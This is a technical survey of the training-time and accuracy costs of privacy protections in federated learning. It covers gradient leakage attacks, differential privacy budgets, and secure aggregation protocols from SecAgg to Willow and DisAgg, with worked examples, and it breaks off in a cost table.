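# The cost of cryptographic and privacy protections in collaborative training: training time and model quality

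## Collaborative training, its protections, and how overhead is counted

In collaborative training, several parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine learning model without handing their data to one another. The best-known form is federated learning, in which participants keep their data and a coordinator combines what they compute from it. The results they send can still reveal a good deal about the data, so system builders add cryptography, isolated hardware or random noise. These protections can increase training time, bandwidth or memory use, or reduce the quality of the finished model. The size of these effects depends largely on where in the training process the protection is applied.

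### One federated round

The participants who hold data are called clients, and the coordinator is called the server. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of secure aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, describes a round as beginning when the server sends the same model to every client. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results and sends out the average, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. In large systems, only some of the clients, called the cohort, take part in each round.

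Each client sends an update, the change its training made to the model's parameters. The update contains one number per parameter, so at four bytes each, a model of 10 million parameters requires every client to send 40 MB per round. In federated averaging (FedAvg), clients usually take many training steps between exchanges. In the notation of *SoK*, a survey of attacks on federated learning (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a client with N examples that makes E passes over them in batches of B takes EN/B steps per round. With 1,000 examples, five passes and batches of 50, the client takes 100 steps before sending its update. In the simpler variant, FedSGD, the client takes a single step on all its data and sends the gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which to move each parameter.

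*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) proposed a looser definition of federated learning, based on the control clients keep over their data and over the programs that may use it, instead of on where the data is stored. Google has since built a system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and only programs published in advance can decrypt it (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

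### The same sum inside a data centre

In data-parallel training, every machine holds a copy of the model, computes a gradient on its own slice of the data, and needs the sum of all the gradients before it can take the next step. An all-reduce is the operation that gives every machine this sum. A central "parameter server" can add the gradients, much as a federated server does, but its network link becomes a bottleneck as more machines join.

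The usual remedy is to arrange the machines in a ring. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce* (Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr, 2026) describes the procedure for N machines. Each machine cuts its gradient into N chunks. In every step, each machine passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers to it. After N−1 steps, each machine holds the complete sum of one chunk. The machines then pass the finished chunks round the ring in another N−1 steps. For a gradient of M bytes, each machine sends a total of 2(N−1)/N × M bytes. With a 4 GB gradient, this is 7 GB per machine for eight machines and just under 8 GB for a thousand. In the naive method that *The Life of a Token* (2026) uses for comparison, every machine sends its whole gradient to all the others, so eight machines would send 28 GB each.

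Fazel and colleagues give the completion time, when nothing varies, as

2(N−1)(α + βM/N) + (N−1)γM/N

where α is the fixed delay of starting a transfer, β the time to send a byte and γ the time to add one. The formula also shows how a protection would scale. If encryption adds a fixed delay to each message, that delay joins α, and the ring pays it 2(N−1) times, so it grows with every machine. If encryption adds time per byte, it joins β, and the bill levels off at about twice the gradient's size however many machines there are.

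Real machines also waste time waiting for one another, even in unprotected training. In the model that Fazel and colleagues analyse, with identical machines and highly variable (exponentially distributed) delays, the chance that a machine is idle during the all-reduce approaches 50% as the ring grows. This figure depends on the assumed randomness, and steadier delays would cause less idling.

Data-centre training differs from federated training mainly in how often machines communicate. Machines in a data centre exchange gradients after every training step, over very fast links, while a federated client may take 100 steps between exchanges and then use a home connection.

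### Cross-device and cross-silo training

Federated systems are either cross-device or cross-silo. Cross-device training uses phones or other devices and can involve millions of clients. Cross-silo training joins organisations, sometimes as few as two but more often dozens or hundreds, according to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021). Hospitals have used cross-silo training on medical records, and banks have used it on payment data to detect fraud.

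Hospitals and phones differ more in their constraints than in their numbers. A hospital has servers, a stable connection and staff who can restart a failed job. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) reports that phones generally communicate over Wi-Fi or slower connections, and that a phone drops out of a round when it no longer meets the battery, network or idleness requirements. A protocol that needs every client to respond three times in a row may therefore work with five hospitals but fail with five thousand phones.

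### Why plain updates leak

A client computes its update from private examples, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct those examples from the update. The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovered 94–100% of batches of up to 128 ImageNet photographs from one FedSGD round, without tampering with the model.

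*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a client rather than the server. A client sees the model before and after a round, so it can work out the average gradient and remove its own share. It then guesses sentences, checks each guess against the remaining gradient, subtracts the ones that fit and searches again. In a test with a language model of 160 million parameters and four other clients, each holding 32 short film-review sentences, the attack recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word. Adding random noise to the gradients reduced that to zero at every noise level tested.

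Other researchers think the danger is smaller. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested attacks that search for an image whose gradient matches the observed one in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025). They concluded that these attacks are unlikely to succeed against modern vision models, even when the client trained on a single image. Du and colleagues found that such attacks weaken as clients take more local steps. I don't think these results refute the newer ones, because Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi solve for the images directly and Shrikanth and colleagues attack text.

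Their text attack is also limited, because recovery falls towards zero as the average includes more text, and the full version works on only one family of language-model designs.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project went no further after the national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might expose patient information.

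### What each protection hides, and from whom

Designers usually start by assuming an "honest-but-curious" adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. The five main protections guard against different adversaries of this kind.

| Protection | Outline | What it hides, and from whom | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Clients disguise their updates with masks that cancel in the sum | Each single update, from the server | The sum, and the model built from it |
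| Homomorphic encryption (HE) | Clients encrypt their updates, and the server adds them without decrypting | Each single update, from the server | The sum, to whoever holds the key |
| Multi-party computation (MPC) | Parties compute jointly, often on values split into meaningless pieces | Each party's inputs, from the computing parties | The output, and whatever it implies about the inputs |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | An isolated area of a processor decrypts and processes the data | The data, from the machine's operator | Whatever the approved program releases |
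| Differential privacy (DP) | Training limits each contribution and adds noise | One record's or person's influence, from anyone who sees the released model | Patterns that many people share |

Hiding individual updates from the server does not protect their sum. If only two hospitals use secure aggregation, either can subtract its own update from the total to get the other's. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues needs only the broadcast model and the attacker's own update, so secure aggregation would not stop it. Of the protections covered here, only differential privacy limits what the finished model reveals.

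*A glossary of differential privacy terms* distinguishes three arrangements by where the noise is added. In central DP, a trusted party holds the data and adds relatively little noise to the result. In local DP, each person randomises their own data, which removes the need for a trusted party but reduces accuracy much more. Distributed DP falls between the two. Clients can each add a little noise and use secure aggregation so that the server sees only the noisy total. This arrangement therefore incurs the overhead of both the noise and the secure aggregation.

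Trusted hardware shifts trust to the chip's maker and the program running inside. Daly and colleagues write that the operator of Google's system can still see which encrypted uploads each training round uses, though not their contents. They also acknowledge that current hardware has known security limitations.

### What a privacy budget means

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training procedure, on datasets that differ in one record or one person. For any set of possible results S, it requires

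Pr[result in S, first dataset] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, second dataset] + δ

and the same with the datasets swapped. Epsilon (ε) caps the factor by which one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the cap fails, and designers set it very low.

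An attacker may examine a model to tell whether a certain person's data was used to train it. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) sets out bounds on how often this can succeed. If the attacker accepts a 1% rate of false alarms and δ is zero, they can correctly detect the person at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1, 20% at ε = 3 and 99% at ε = 5. A real attack may succeed far less often.

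Privacy loss is described as a "budget" because it adds up. If a system publishes two results about the same data, their epsilons add, and so do their deltas. For long training runs, engineers often measure privacy loss with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) instead. Its single parameter, ρ, also adds across rounds and is better suited to Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The noise multiplier z is the noise's standard deviation divided by the largest contribution allowed, and one release with multiplier z has a privacy loss of ρ = 1/(2z²). A client that takes part in 100 rounds at z = 10 therefore has a total ρ of 0.5. Running four times as many rounds on the same budget requires twice the noise in each round.

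Converting ρ back into a single pair of ε and δ can be misleading. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data, and that pair alone would allow an attacker to succeed almost every time. Terada and colleagues worked from the underlying zCDP guarantee and found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it is as strict as ε = 4.25, which limits an attacker's detection rate to about 70%. Two published epsilons are comparable only if they share the same δ, a similar conversion method and the same unit of protection. The unit matters because a guarantee for one record is much weaker than a guarantee with the same ε for everything a person contributed.

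### Counting the time

The running time of any of these systems splits up in the same way:

**total time = rounds × (local training + protection + transfer + waiting)**

Protection is the time spent on extra computation, such as encrypting, masking or adding noise. Transfer is the number of bytes divided by the link speed, so ciphertexts that are larger than the original numbers add to transfer time, not protection time. Waiting covers slow clients, clients that drop out and idle machines. The sum is exact only when the stages run one after another, because systems that send some data while still computing the rest finish sooner.

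Training can involve long waits even without cryptography. Google's older system took 38 days to train a Japanese keyboard model over 3,000 rounds, or about 18 minutes a round, with 6,500 phones in each. Phones could take part only while charging on Wi-Fi with enough battery, and Daly and colleagues count 6.5 million that received work at some point but never finished it. A protocol that adds exchanges to each round gives phones more chances to drop out.

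The overhead ratio is the time training takes with protection divided by the time the same training takes without it. For example, a round without encryption might consist of 60 seconds of local training and 10 seconds of data transfer, with no waiting. Encryption would take 5 seconds and make the data ten times larger.

| | Local training | Encryption | Transfer | Round | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
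| Original link, plain | 60 s | – | 10 s | 70 s | |
| Original link, encrypted | 60 s | 5 s | 100 s | 165 s | 2.4 |
| Link ten times faster, plain | 60 s | – | 1 s | 61 s | |
| Link ten times faster, encrypted | 60 s | 5 s | 10 s | 75 s | 1.2 |

The encryption is identical in both cases, but 90 of the 95 seconds it adds on the original link are transfer time, most of which a faster network removes. The ratio depends just as much on local training time. If clients trained for 600 seconds instead of 60 on the original link, it would fall to 1.16 (705 against 610 seconds), and if they trained for 6 seconds it would rise to 6.9. A ratio reported without the network and the amount of local work is therefore a poor measure of the encryption's overhead.

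The overheads described so far are for a single round. Secure aggregation, homomorphic encryption of updates and trusted hardware compute the same average as unprotected training, apart from some rounding, so the model should need about as many rounds and end up about as good. Differential privacy changes the average. It adds some computation to each round, but its larger effect is usually that the model needs more rounds or stays worse however long it trains.

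*PrivacyBench* (Obiefuna, Oyeneye and colleagues, 2026) measured training time and accuracy on one task, sorting brain scans into four stages of dementia. Three clients trained an image model with 11.7 million parameters on Google Cloud machines with two Tesla T4 GPUs. Plain federated training took 11.4 minutes and reached 98% accuracy. Secure aggregation took 17.5 minutes, about 1.5 times as long, and accuracy stayed at 98%. Differential privacy took 235.6 minutes, about 21 times as long as plain training, and accuracy fell to 13%, worse than random guessing among the four stages. The differential privacy run failed to train a usable model, and with only three clients, little of the noise averages out, so the result is a poor guide to how differential privacy affects training time and accuracy in general.

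The secure-aggregation figure also needs careful interpretation, because total training time doesn't distinguish slower rounds from additional ones. On the same task and machines, an image model with 86.6 million parameters took 40.1 minutes to train without secure aggregation and 40.4 minutes with it. The protocol is unlikely to add six minutes for the small model but only about 20 seconds for one seven times larger. Training stopped once accuracy had not improved for a while, so the runs may well have had different numbers of rounds.

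## Secure aggregation with pairwise masks

A federated server needs only the sum of the clients' updates. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) showed how phones can give a server that sum without revealing any single update, even when some phones drop out partway through. Each client adds random numbers, called masks, to its update before uploading it. Every pair of clients shares a mask, which one client adds and the other subtracts, so these masks cancel when the server sums the uploads.

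Anonymous messaging systems called dining cryptographers networks used cancelling masks before federated learning existed, but everyone had to start again if one participant quit. Much of the design and overhead of the 2017 protocol, usually called SecAgg, comes from handling clients that quit.

### The protocol step by step

Masking works on whole numbers, so each client clips the values in its update to a fixed range and rounds them to integers. All later arithmetic is modulo some number R, which means that a total reaching R starts again from zero, like the hours on a clock. A mask drawn evenly from 0 to R−1 hides a value completely, because every result is equally likely. Four exchanges with the server follow:

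1. Each client creates two pairs of keys and sends the public half of each to the server, which passes them on. By Diffie–Hellman key agreement, two clients can each combine their own secret key with the other's public key and arrive at the same secret number. The server, which has only the public keys, cannot compute it.
2. Each client picks another random number, the seed of a private mask. Using Shamir's secret sharing, it splits both this seed and the secret key behind its pairwise masks into n shares, one per client. Any t shares rebuild the secret, and fewer reveal nothing. The second key pair serves to encrypt the shares, which travel through the server.
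3. Each client runs a pseudorandom generator to stretch its short secrets into masks as long as the update. It adds its private mask, adds or subtracts each pairwise mask, and uploads the result.
4. The server announces which clients have uploaded. For each of those, the remaining clients send in their shares of the private seed. For each client that dropped out after step 2, they send in their shares of its secret key, from which the server recomputes the pairwise masks that nothing has cancelled. It subtracts all of these and is left with the sum.

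A dishonest server could give clients conflicting lists of who dropped out and so collect shares it should not have. To guard against this, the protocol adds another exchange, in which the clients sign the list of survivors and check one another's signatures. The threshold t must exceed half the clients if the server acts alone, and two thirds if the server may collude with up to a third of them. In the second case, the round can finish only if fewer than a third of the clients drop out.

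### An example with three clients

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 12, 25 and 7, and work modulo 100 with a threshold of two shares. In each pair, the client that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Value | Private mask | A–B mask | A–C mask | B–C mask | Total | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | +45 | +64 | +31 | | 152 | 52 |
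| B | 25 | +70 | −64 | | +88 | 119 | 19 |
| C | 7 | +50 | | −31 | −88 | −62 | 38 |

If all three upload, the server adds 52, 19 and 38 to get 109, which is 9 modulo 100. The private masks add up to 165, which is 65 modulo 100. Subtracting 65 from 9 gives −56, which is 44 modulo 100 and matches the true sum, 12 + 25 + 7.

If C drops out just before uploading, the server has only 52 + 19 = 71. Subtracting the private masks of A and B, which total 115, or 15 modulo 100, leaves 56. This still includes the masks 31 and 88, which C's upload would have cancelled. A and B send the server their shares of C's secret key, so it can recompute these two masks and subtract them. The result is 56 − 119 = −63, or 37 modulo 100, which equals 12 + 25, the sum for the two remaining clients.

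The private mask protects C's value if C's upload arrives late, after the server has learned C's pairwise masks. The server can then add those masks back to 38, which gives 157, or 57 modulo 100. This is C's actual value, 7, plus a random private mask the server doesn't know; without that mask, the server would have recovered the 7. A and B will not help remove it, because no client releases both kinds of share for the same client in one round.

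### How the costs grow

Suppose n clients train a model with d parameters. Each client agrees on n − 1 keys, prepares shares for n recipients, and expands about n secrets into masks of d numbers each. The work per share grows with the threshold, and so with n. Each client's total work therefore grows as n² + nd. The nd term dominates for any sizeable model, and Bonawitz and colleagues found that generating masks took almost all of the computing time.

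Traffic grows more slowly. Exchanging full-length masks would have taken traffic proportional to dn² across the system, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, calculated for an early version. Sending only keys and shares, at 256 bits apiece, brings each client's total to

**256(7n − 4) + d⌈log₂R⌉ bits**

The second part is the masked update. Each number needs more bits than it did before masking because R must be large enough to hold the whole sum. A 16-bit value can be as large as 65,535, so 1,024 of them can add up to 67,107,840, which takes 26 bits.

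The 2017 paper gives the expansion over sending 16-bit values unprotected, and the formula splits it into two parts:

| Clients | Parameters | Wider numbers | Keys and shares | Total expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.05 million | 1.625 | 0.109 | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | 16.8 million | 1.875 | 0.109 | 1.98 |
| 16,384 | 1.05 million | 1.875 | 1.750 | 3.62 |

In the first two rows, nearly all of the extra traffic comes from the wider numbers. Measured against ordinary 32-bit values, the 1.73 in the first row would be 0.87, a saving, though clients without secure aggregation could also round their updates and save more. With short vectors, most of the extra traffic comes from the keys and shares. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) treats this overhead as a main weakness of masking. For 1,000 parameters and 1,024 clients, the formula gives an expansion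 of more than 100.

The server's work depends heavily on how many clients drop out. The server removes one private mask for each client that finishes, but each client that drops out also leaves a pairwise mask in the upload of every client that finishes. With n clients and k dropouts, the server must generate (k + 1)(n − k) masks of d numbers each. With 1,000 clients, that is 1,000 masks if everyone stays, 90,900 if a tenth drop out and 210,700 if three tenths do. At a fixed nonzero dropout rate, the server's work grows as dn².

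Bonawitz and colleagues timed a single-threaded Java prototype on a 3.5 GHz Xeon workstation, with 100,000 numbers of 24 bits per client. They assumed an honest-but-curious server and left out network delays:

| Clients | Work per client | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% drop out | Server, 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2.0 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 4.9 s | 181 s | 414 s |

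These times cover only the protocol, with no unprotected run for comparison, and a modern multi-threaded server would be much faster. The way the times scale is less dated than the times themselves. With 1,000 clients, going from 10% to 30% dropouts multiplies the number of masks by 2.3, and the measured unmasking time rose by the same factor, at about 2 ms per mask.

### Fewer neighbours

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) introduced SecAgg+, in which each client exchanges keys, shares and masks only with a small set of neighbours in a random graph, instead of with every other client. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients.

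With g neighbours in place of n clients in the derivation above, a client's work falls from n² + nd to g² + gd, and each dropout leaves at most g masks to remove. If each of 1,000 clients had 40 neighbours and a tenth of the clients dropped out, the server would generate about 4,500 masks instead of 90,900. Bell and colleagues calculate that, with an honest-but-curious server, each of a billion clients would do about as much work as each of a thousand did under the 2017 protocol.

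The graph can't be too sparse. If dropouts split it into separate clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster, and the server learns several small sums instead of one large sum. Each client also needs enough surviving neighbours to rebuild its secrets, but too few dishonest neighbours to rebuild them without the others. A cheating server makes these requirements harder to meet because it can choose which clients to declare dropped. Even against such a server, Bell and colleagues' protocol for 10,000 clients needs each client to communicate with only 3% of the others.

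The sparse graph does not reduce the size of the masked update. Every client still uploads d numbers, each with enough bits to hold the sum.

### What rounding does to accuracy

Modular addition introduces no error, so the server gets the exact sum of the rounded updates. Unless the designers also add noise for differential privacy, any loss of accuracy comes from clipping and rounding.

With enough bits, the rounding can be very fine. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.server.workflow.secure_aggregation.secagg_workflow* (2025), part of the open-source federated learning framework Flower, by default limits each parameter to between −8 and 8 and rounds it to one of 2²² levels, about 0.000004 apart. The masks are modulo 2³², so 1,024 such values can be added without overflow.

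When bandwidth is tight, designers have to divide a fixed number of bits between finer rounding steps and room for the sum. In *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), pushing the chance of overflow towards zero made the steps too coarse, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022) states that ruling out overflow takes ⌈log₂n⌉ extra bits per parameter. Its experiments with fewer extra bits produced more overflows, but found no strong link between the number of extra bits and accuracy. Some overflow therefore seems tolerable, at least in the models tested.

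Most measurements find that rounding reduces accuracy very little. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) reports that when clients rounded values to 16 bits, or even 8, accuracy was comparable to training on unprotected 32-bit values. *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy* (2026) describes work that also added noise, where 16 bits per parameter nearly matched 32.

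Rounding can still make training less steady. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) tested a different masking protocol, in which clients round to different precisions. Ten clients trained a model of 44,426 parameters on handwritten digits for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was close to that of plain federated averaging, but accuracy fluctuated more from round to round, especially when the clients' precisions differed more. Recognizing handwritten digits is an easy task, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

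### A test on clinical brain recordings

Rajabi and Toorani (2026) compared several versions of the protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*. The task was to tell normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity), using a small model with 60,034 parameters. They trained for 100 rounds with 10, 40 and 70 simulated clients on a single computer with an Intel Core i7-13650HX processor, 24 GB of memory and an RTX 5070 graphics card.

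The semi-honest version is designed for an honest-but-curious server and follows SecAgg+, with 5, 9 or 11 neighbours per client. The malicious version adds commitments to the public keys and signed messages, which make it harder for the server to give clients conflicting accounts of who took part. In the verifiable versions, each client also sends a short numerical summary of its update to a separate "notary", and the clients use the combined summaries to check the server's sum. This check assumes that the notary and server do not collude, and it does not detect when the server leaves a client out of both the sum and the list of participants.

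Each cell gives the totals over 100 rounds for 10, 40 and 70 clients:

| Version | Aggregation stage (s) | Whole run (hours) | Protocol traffic (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.9 | 1.75 / 2.85 / 5.00 | not recorded |
| Original SecAgg | 11 / 179 / 814 | 2.74 / 4.59 / 8.42 | 0.25 / 1.12 / 2.15 |
| Semi-honest | 9 / 25 / 49 | 2.73 / 4.44 / 7.76 | 0.25 / 1.00 / 1.77 |
| Malicious | 26 / 48 / 76 | 2.74 / 4.47 / 7.82 | 0.26 / 1.10 / 2.00 |
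| Semi-honest, verifiable | 32 / 98 / 174 | 2.77 / 4.48 / 7.89 | 0.49 / 1.98 / 3.48 |
| Malicious, verifiable | 50 / 121 / 202 | 2.75 / 4.60 / 7.92 | 0.50 / 2.07 / 3.72 |

The sparse graph makes little difference with 10 clients, but with 70 it cuts the aggregation stage from 814 seconds to 49. Rajabi and Toorani injected no dropouts, so these times exclude SecAgg's slowest step, removing the masks of missing clients. SecAgg's server time still grew faster than the square of the number of clients. A likely reason is that rebuilding secrets from shares takes time proportional to the cube of that number unless the software reuses intermediate results.

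The semi-honest version uses about 250 kB of traffic per client per round, slightly more than the 240 kB the parameters occupy at four bytes each. Verification nearly doubles the traffic, mainly because the server has to send the complete sum back to every client for checking.

Protected runs took 1.55 to 1.68 times as long as unprotected ones, but cryptography accounts for almost none of the difference. With 70 clients, the semi-honest version added 2.75 hours. The aggregation stage took 49 seconds of that, and the clients' own protocol work averaged 1.9 seconds each. Together these account for less than 2% of the added time, even if the computer handled the clients one at a time. The rest presumably came from how the simulator handled the extra exchanges. Training and evaluation also took longer in the protected runs (338 against 233 seconds for training with 40 clients), although masking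 changes neither task. The two sets of runs evidently differed in more than masking, so 1.55 is an unreliable estimate of how much secure aggregation slows training.

Accuracy, averaged over the 100 rounds, was about 79% with 10 clients, 67–78% with 40 and 59–66% with 70. Rajabi and Toorani warn against attributing the drop to the number of clients, because the data changed as well. The 10-client runs trained on 2,000 recordings, 250 per client, while the 70-client run had 1,008, or 18 per client. They ran the 70-client test only once and did not use the same data split for every version. With 40 clients, the semi-honest version scored 70% without the notary and 78% with it. The notary never alters an update, so gaps of this size can arise from the data split and chance. The logs contain no accuracy for unprotected training, so the study cannot show how rounding affected accuracy.

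### Waiting for slow clients

Tests on a single machine leave out much of the waiting that happens on a real network. Bonawitz and colleagues also ran their protocol between separate data centres, with 100,000 62-bit numbers per client. With 1,000 clients, a round took each client 23.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.7 seconds of computation in the workstation test. The wider numbers and competition for processors explain some of the gap, but the 23.5 seconds also include network delays and time spent waiting for other clients.

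In an unprotected round, the server waits for slow clients once, when they upload. With SecAgg, it may have to wait at each of four exchanges. Suppose each of 1,000 clients has a 1% chance of stalling for a minute at any given exchange. About ten will stall at each exchange, and the chance that none does is 0.004%. A server that waits for everyone therefore loses about four minutes per round instead of one. Clients need new masks every round, so they cannot avoid these waits by reusing an earlier set-up. If a client reused a mask, the server could subtract one upload from the other and learn how the client's update had changed. *Flamingo* (2023) identifies this repeated set-up, with every client involved in every step, as a major obstacle to using such protocols for a full training run.

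The server can set a deadline and treat late clients as dropouts, which replaces waiting with extra computation. If ten of 1,000 clients miss the upload, SecAgg's server must generate 9,900 extra masks, which would take about 20 seconds at the 2017 prototype's speed. With 40 neighbours per client, it must generate at most 400, which takes less than a second. Fast recovery makes short deadlines practical, but if a deadline is too short, too few clients may remain to rebuild the secrets, and the round fails. Rajabi and Toorani's server aborts the round if more than 10% of clients are missing at any stage. Flower Labs' default has no time limit, so one unresponsive phone could hold up a round indefinitely.

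Faster cryptography would not remove these delays. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) instead lets each client send a single message whenever it is ready.

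## Secure aggregation with one message per client

Pairwise masks work poorly for very large groups because the first clients to join cannot finish until the last have joined and exchanged keys. Bell-Clark and colleagues give the example of a server that needs 10,000 phones when ten new ones report each second. The last phone arrives more than 15 minutes after the first, and by then many of the early ones have gone offline. Newer protocols let each client upload once and leave. A small committee, usually made up of other clients, then gives the server what it needs to unmask the sum. These protocols stay private only while enough of the committee is honest, because members who colluded with the server could help it unmask individual clients' updates.

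### Flamingo

Flamingo keeps the pairwise masks. Its committee is made up of randomly chosen clients, called decryptors, who go through set-up once and then serve for many rounds. An ordinary client sends one masked update per round. The decryptors then decrypt material from every client so that the server can remove the remaining masks, so their work grows with the number of clients. Most of the decryptors must be honest.

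Clients can prepare pairwise masks ahead of time only if they know their partners. Flamingo therefore needs a directory of every client's public key. It also fixes each round's participants in advance, and a large share of them must be online for that round. Bell-Clark and colleagues argue that relaxing these conditions would reintroduce waiting, because the server would have to gather a round's clients before pairing them.

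### OPA

*OPA* (One-shot Private Aggregation; Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) replaces pairwise masks with a single mask per client, which each client expands from a random seed it picks itself. The generator preserves addition, so the mask made from the sum of two seeds equals the sum of their two masks, apart from small rounding errors. A server that learns the sum of all the seeds can therefore compute the sum of all the masks.

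The client's single message has two parts. One is the masked update, which the server keeps. The other holds shares of the seed, encrypted for the committee members, and the server forwards them. Each member adds up the shares it receives and returns the total. The server can rebuild the sum of the seeds from enough of these totals, but it can't rebuild any individual seed.

In a toy version, each client's mask is seven times its seed, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Client A has the value 12 and the seed 3, so its mask is 21 and it uploads 33. Client B has the value 25 and the seed 8, so its mask is 56 and it uploads 81. The uploads add up to 114, which reduces to 14. The committee reveals that the seeds add up to 11, so the combined mask is 77. Subtracting 77 from 14 gives -63, which reduces to 37, the sum of 12 and 25.

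In practice, a seed is a list of numbers. To make a mask, the client multiplies the seed by a large public matrix and rounds the results. The rounding makes it infeasible to recover the seed from the mask. It also adds errors that grow with the number of clients, n, so clients reserve ⌈log₂n⌉ bits of each number for them, or 17 bits with 100,000 clients.

Dishonest and missing members must together make up less than a third of the committee. The server can use a new random committee each round, and members need no set-up and send only one message each. If 1% of all clients are dishonest and 1% of the members drop out, the chance that a random committee of 50 breaks this limit is at most 5 in 100,000. Over 3,000 rounds, the chance that at least one committee breaks it is at most 15%. For a committee of 100, the same formula gives a bound of about 3 in a billion per round, so long training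 runs need the larger committee.

A cheating server might try to learn one client's update by requesting two sums, one with that client and one without, and subtracting them. OPA prevents this by requiring totals from many committee members for each sum, while each honest member answers only once. For example, suppose 19 members of a 60-member committee are dishonest and the server needs 40 totals to rebuild a sum. Each sum then requires at least 21 honest members, so two different sums would require 42, but the committee has only 41.

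The server could still replace all but one of the clients' messages with encrypted zeros, and the committee would unknowingly help it unmask the remaining one. To prevent this, Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou propose that clients sign their messages, which again requires a directory of every client's public key.

### Willow and WillowFold

Willow appeared alongside OPA at the CRYPTO 2025 conference. Each client encrypts its update with a fresh key, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends both ciphertexts in one message. It can send the message at any time, and nobody needs to know in advance that it will take part. Willow uses lattice encryption, which lets the server add the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, which is then used to decrypt the sum of the updates.

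Keys are short, so the committee's decryption time doesn't depend on the size of the model. However, the members have more to do than in OPA. They create the public key together beforehand and must keep their pieces of the secret key until the end. Decryption takes two exchanges, and the second makes up for members who have dropped out. More than half the members must be honest.

A dishonest client that could see the server's messages might add up the encrypted keys of all earlier clients and submit the negative of the total. Those keys would then cancel, and the committee would decrypt the key of the one honest client that submits afterward. To prevent this, every client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the client knows the key it encrypted but doesn't reveal that key. Making the proof takes up to 1.8 seconds, but a phone can do this before it has an update to send.

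If the server may cheat, Willow adds verifiers, and committee members can fill this role. The verifiers check the clients' proofs and make sure that the server counted no client twice, but they cannot stop the server from leaving clients out or inventing new ones. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 showing that a malicious server may reconstruct clients' data even from aggregated gradients.

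The verifiers' total work grows with n. With 8 million clients, they would receive about 12 GB and need 38 days of processor time in total, based on Willow's measured 1.5 kB and 0.4 seconds per client. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) replaces these separate checks with a single proof that covers the whole sum and that the server can extend as messages arrive. For 8 million clients, the proof is smaller than 60 kB and takes less than a second to check. The committee's work then grows only with the logarithm of n, but the server's side has to build the proof. Hafezi and colleagues also found a gap in Willow's security argument. To rule out the attack with cancelling keys, the clients' proofs need a stronger property than Bell-Clark and colleagues had assumed.

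Google has announced a similar one-message protocol that uses committees of phones to measure how well Android's safety features work. Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe it in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* as a tool for analytics, not for training models.

### DisAgg

*DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, MLSys 2026) has the committee add up the updates and uses no masks. Each client outside the committee publishes a public key, then splits its whole update into encrypted shares, one for each committee member, and uploads them in a single message. The server forwards the shares. Each member, called an aggregator, adds up the shares it receives and returns the total, and the server combines the totals into the sum of the updates. Aggregators contribute no update of their own in that round.

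DisAgg packs ρ numbers into each sharing step, so each share of a d-parameter update contains only d/ρ numbers. Increasing ρ shortens the shares but requires a larger committee, because the server needs totals from ρ + c aggregators, where c is the number of colluding aggregators the protocol can withstand.

Mehmood and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server that picks the aggregators at random. A server that filled the committee of aggregators with colluders could read every update. If the server might cheat, they therefore recommend using a public source of randomness to pick the aggregators. Their main tests allow for 10% of clients colluding and 10% dropping out.

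### What the one-message protocols cost

The first five rows come from different tests, and the last two come from the same simulator. Committee times are per member. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Protocol | Clients (n) | Parameters (d) | Client time | Committee time | Server time | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 1,000 | – | – | – | 2.5 s | – |
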